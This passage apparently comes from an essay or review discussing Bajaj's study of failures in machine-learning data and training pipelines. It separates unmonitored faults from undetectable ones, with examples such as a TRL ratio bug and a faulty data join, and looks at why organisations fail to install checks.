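A missing filter for personal data in a chatbot's answers is an unmonitored failure, and the remedy is to install the filter. An undetectable failure requires a new source of information, such as human judgements of the answers. Bajaj writes that most of the failures in three of her categories were unmonitored rather than undetectable, but she gives no count.

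Whether a fault is undetectable or merely unmonitored depends on which signals count as available. Her main example of an undetectable failure is a bug in TRL, a software library for training language models, which miscalculated a ratio while the training loss and rewards looked normal. No training curve would have revealed the error, and a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. But a programmer could have tested the function on a few numbers with a known correct result, just as an engineer can test resizing code with a picture of stripes, so the bug was merely unmonitored if the specification counts as available.

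The lender's faulty join is similar, since it can be detected from the underlying tables but not from the model's inputs. Detection also depends on access. Facebook could have detected the error in its dataset but wasn't monitoring for it, while outside researchers could hardly have detected it.

Bajaj's count records how a failure surfaced, but not why nobody had installed a check to catch it. Interviewees gave reasons such as divided responsibility, missing documentation and a lack of reward for preventing problems. Adding checks without changing these conditions may achieve little, as at Meta, where engineers abandoned a tool whose thresholds they had to set by hand. But the interviewees were giving their own explanations, and it is easier to blame incentives than to admit an oversight. To test those explanations, researchers would need a company's records of every data fault it found,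 including those staff fixed within an hour, and of who was responsible for each step.
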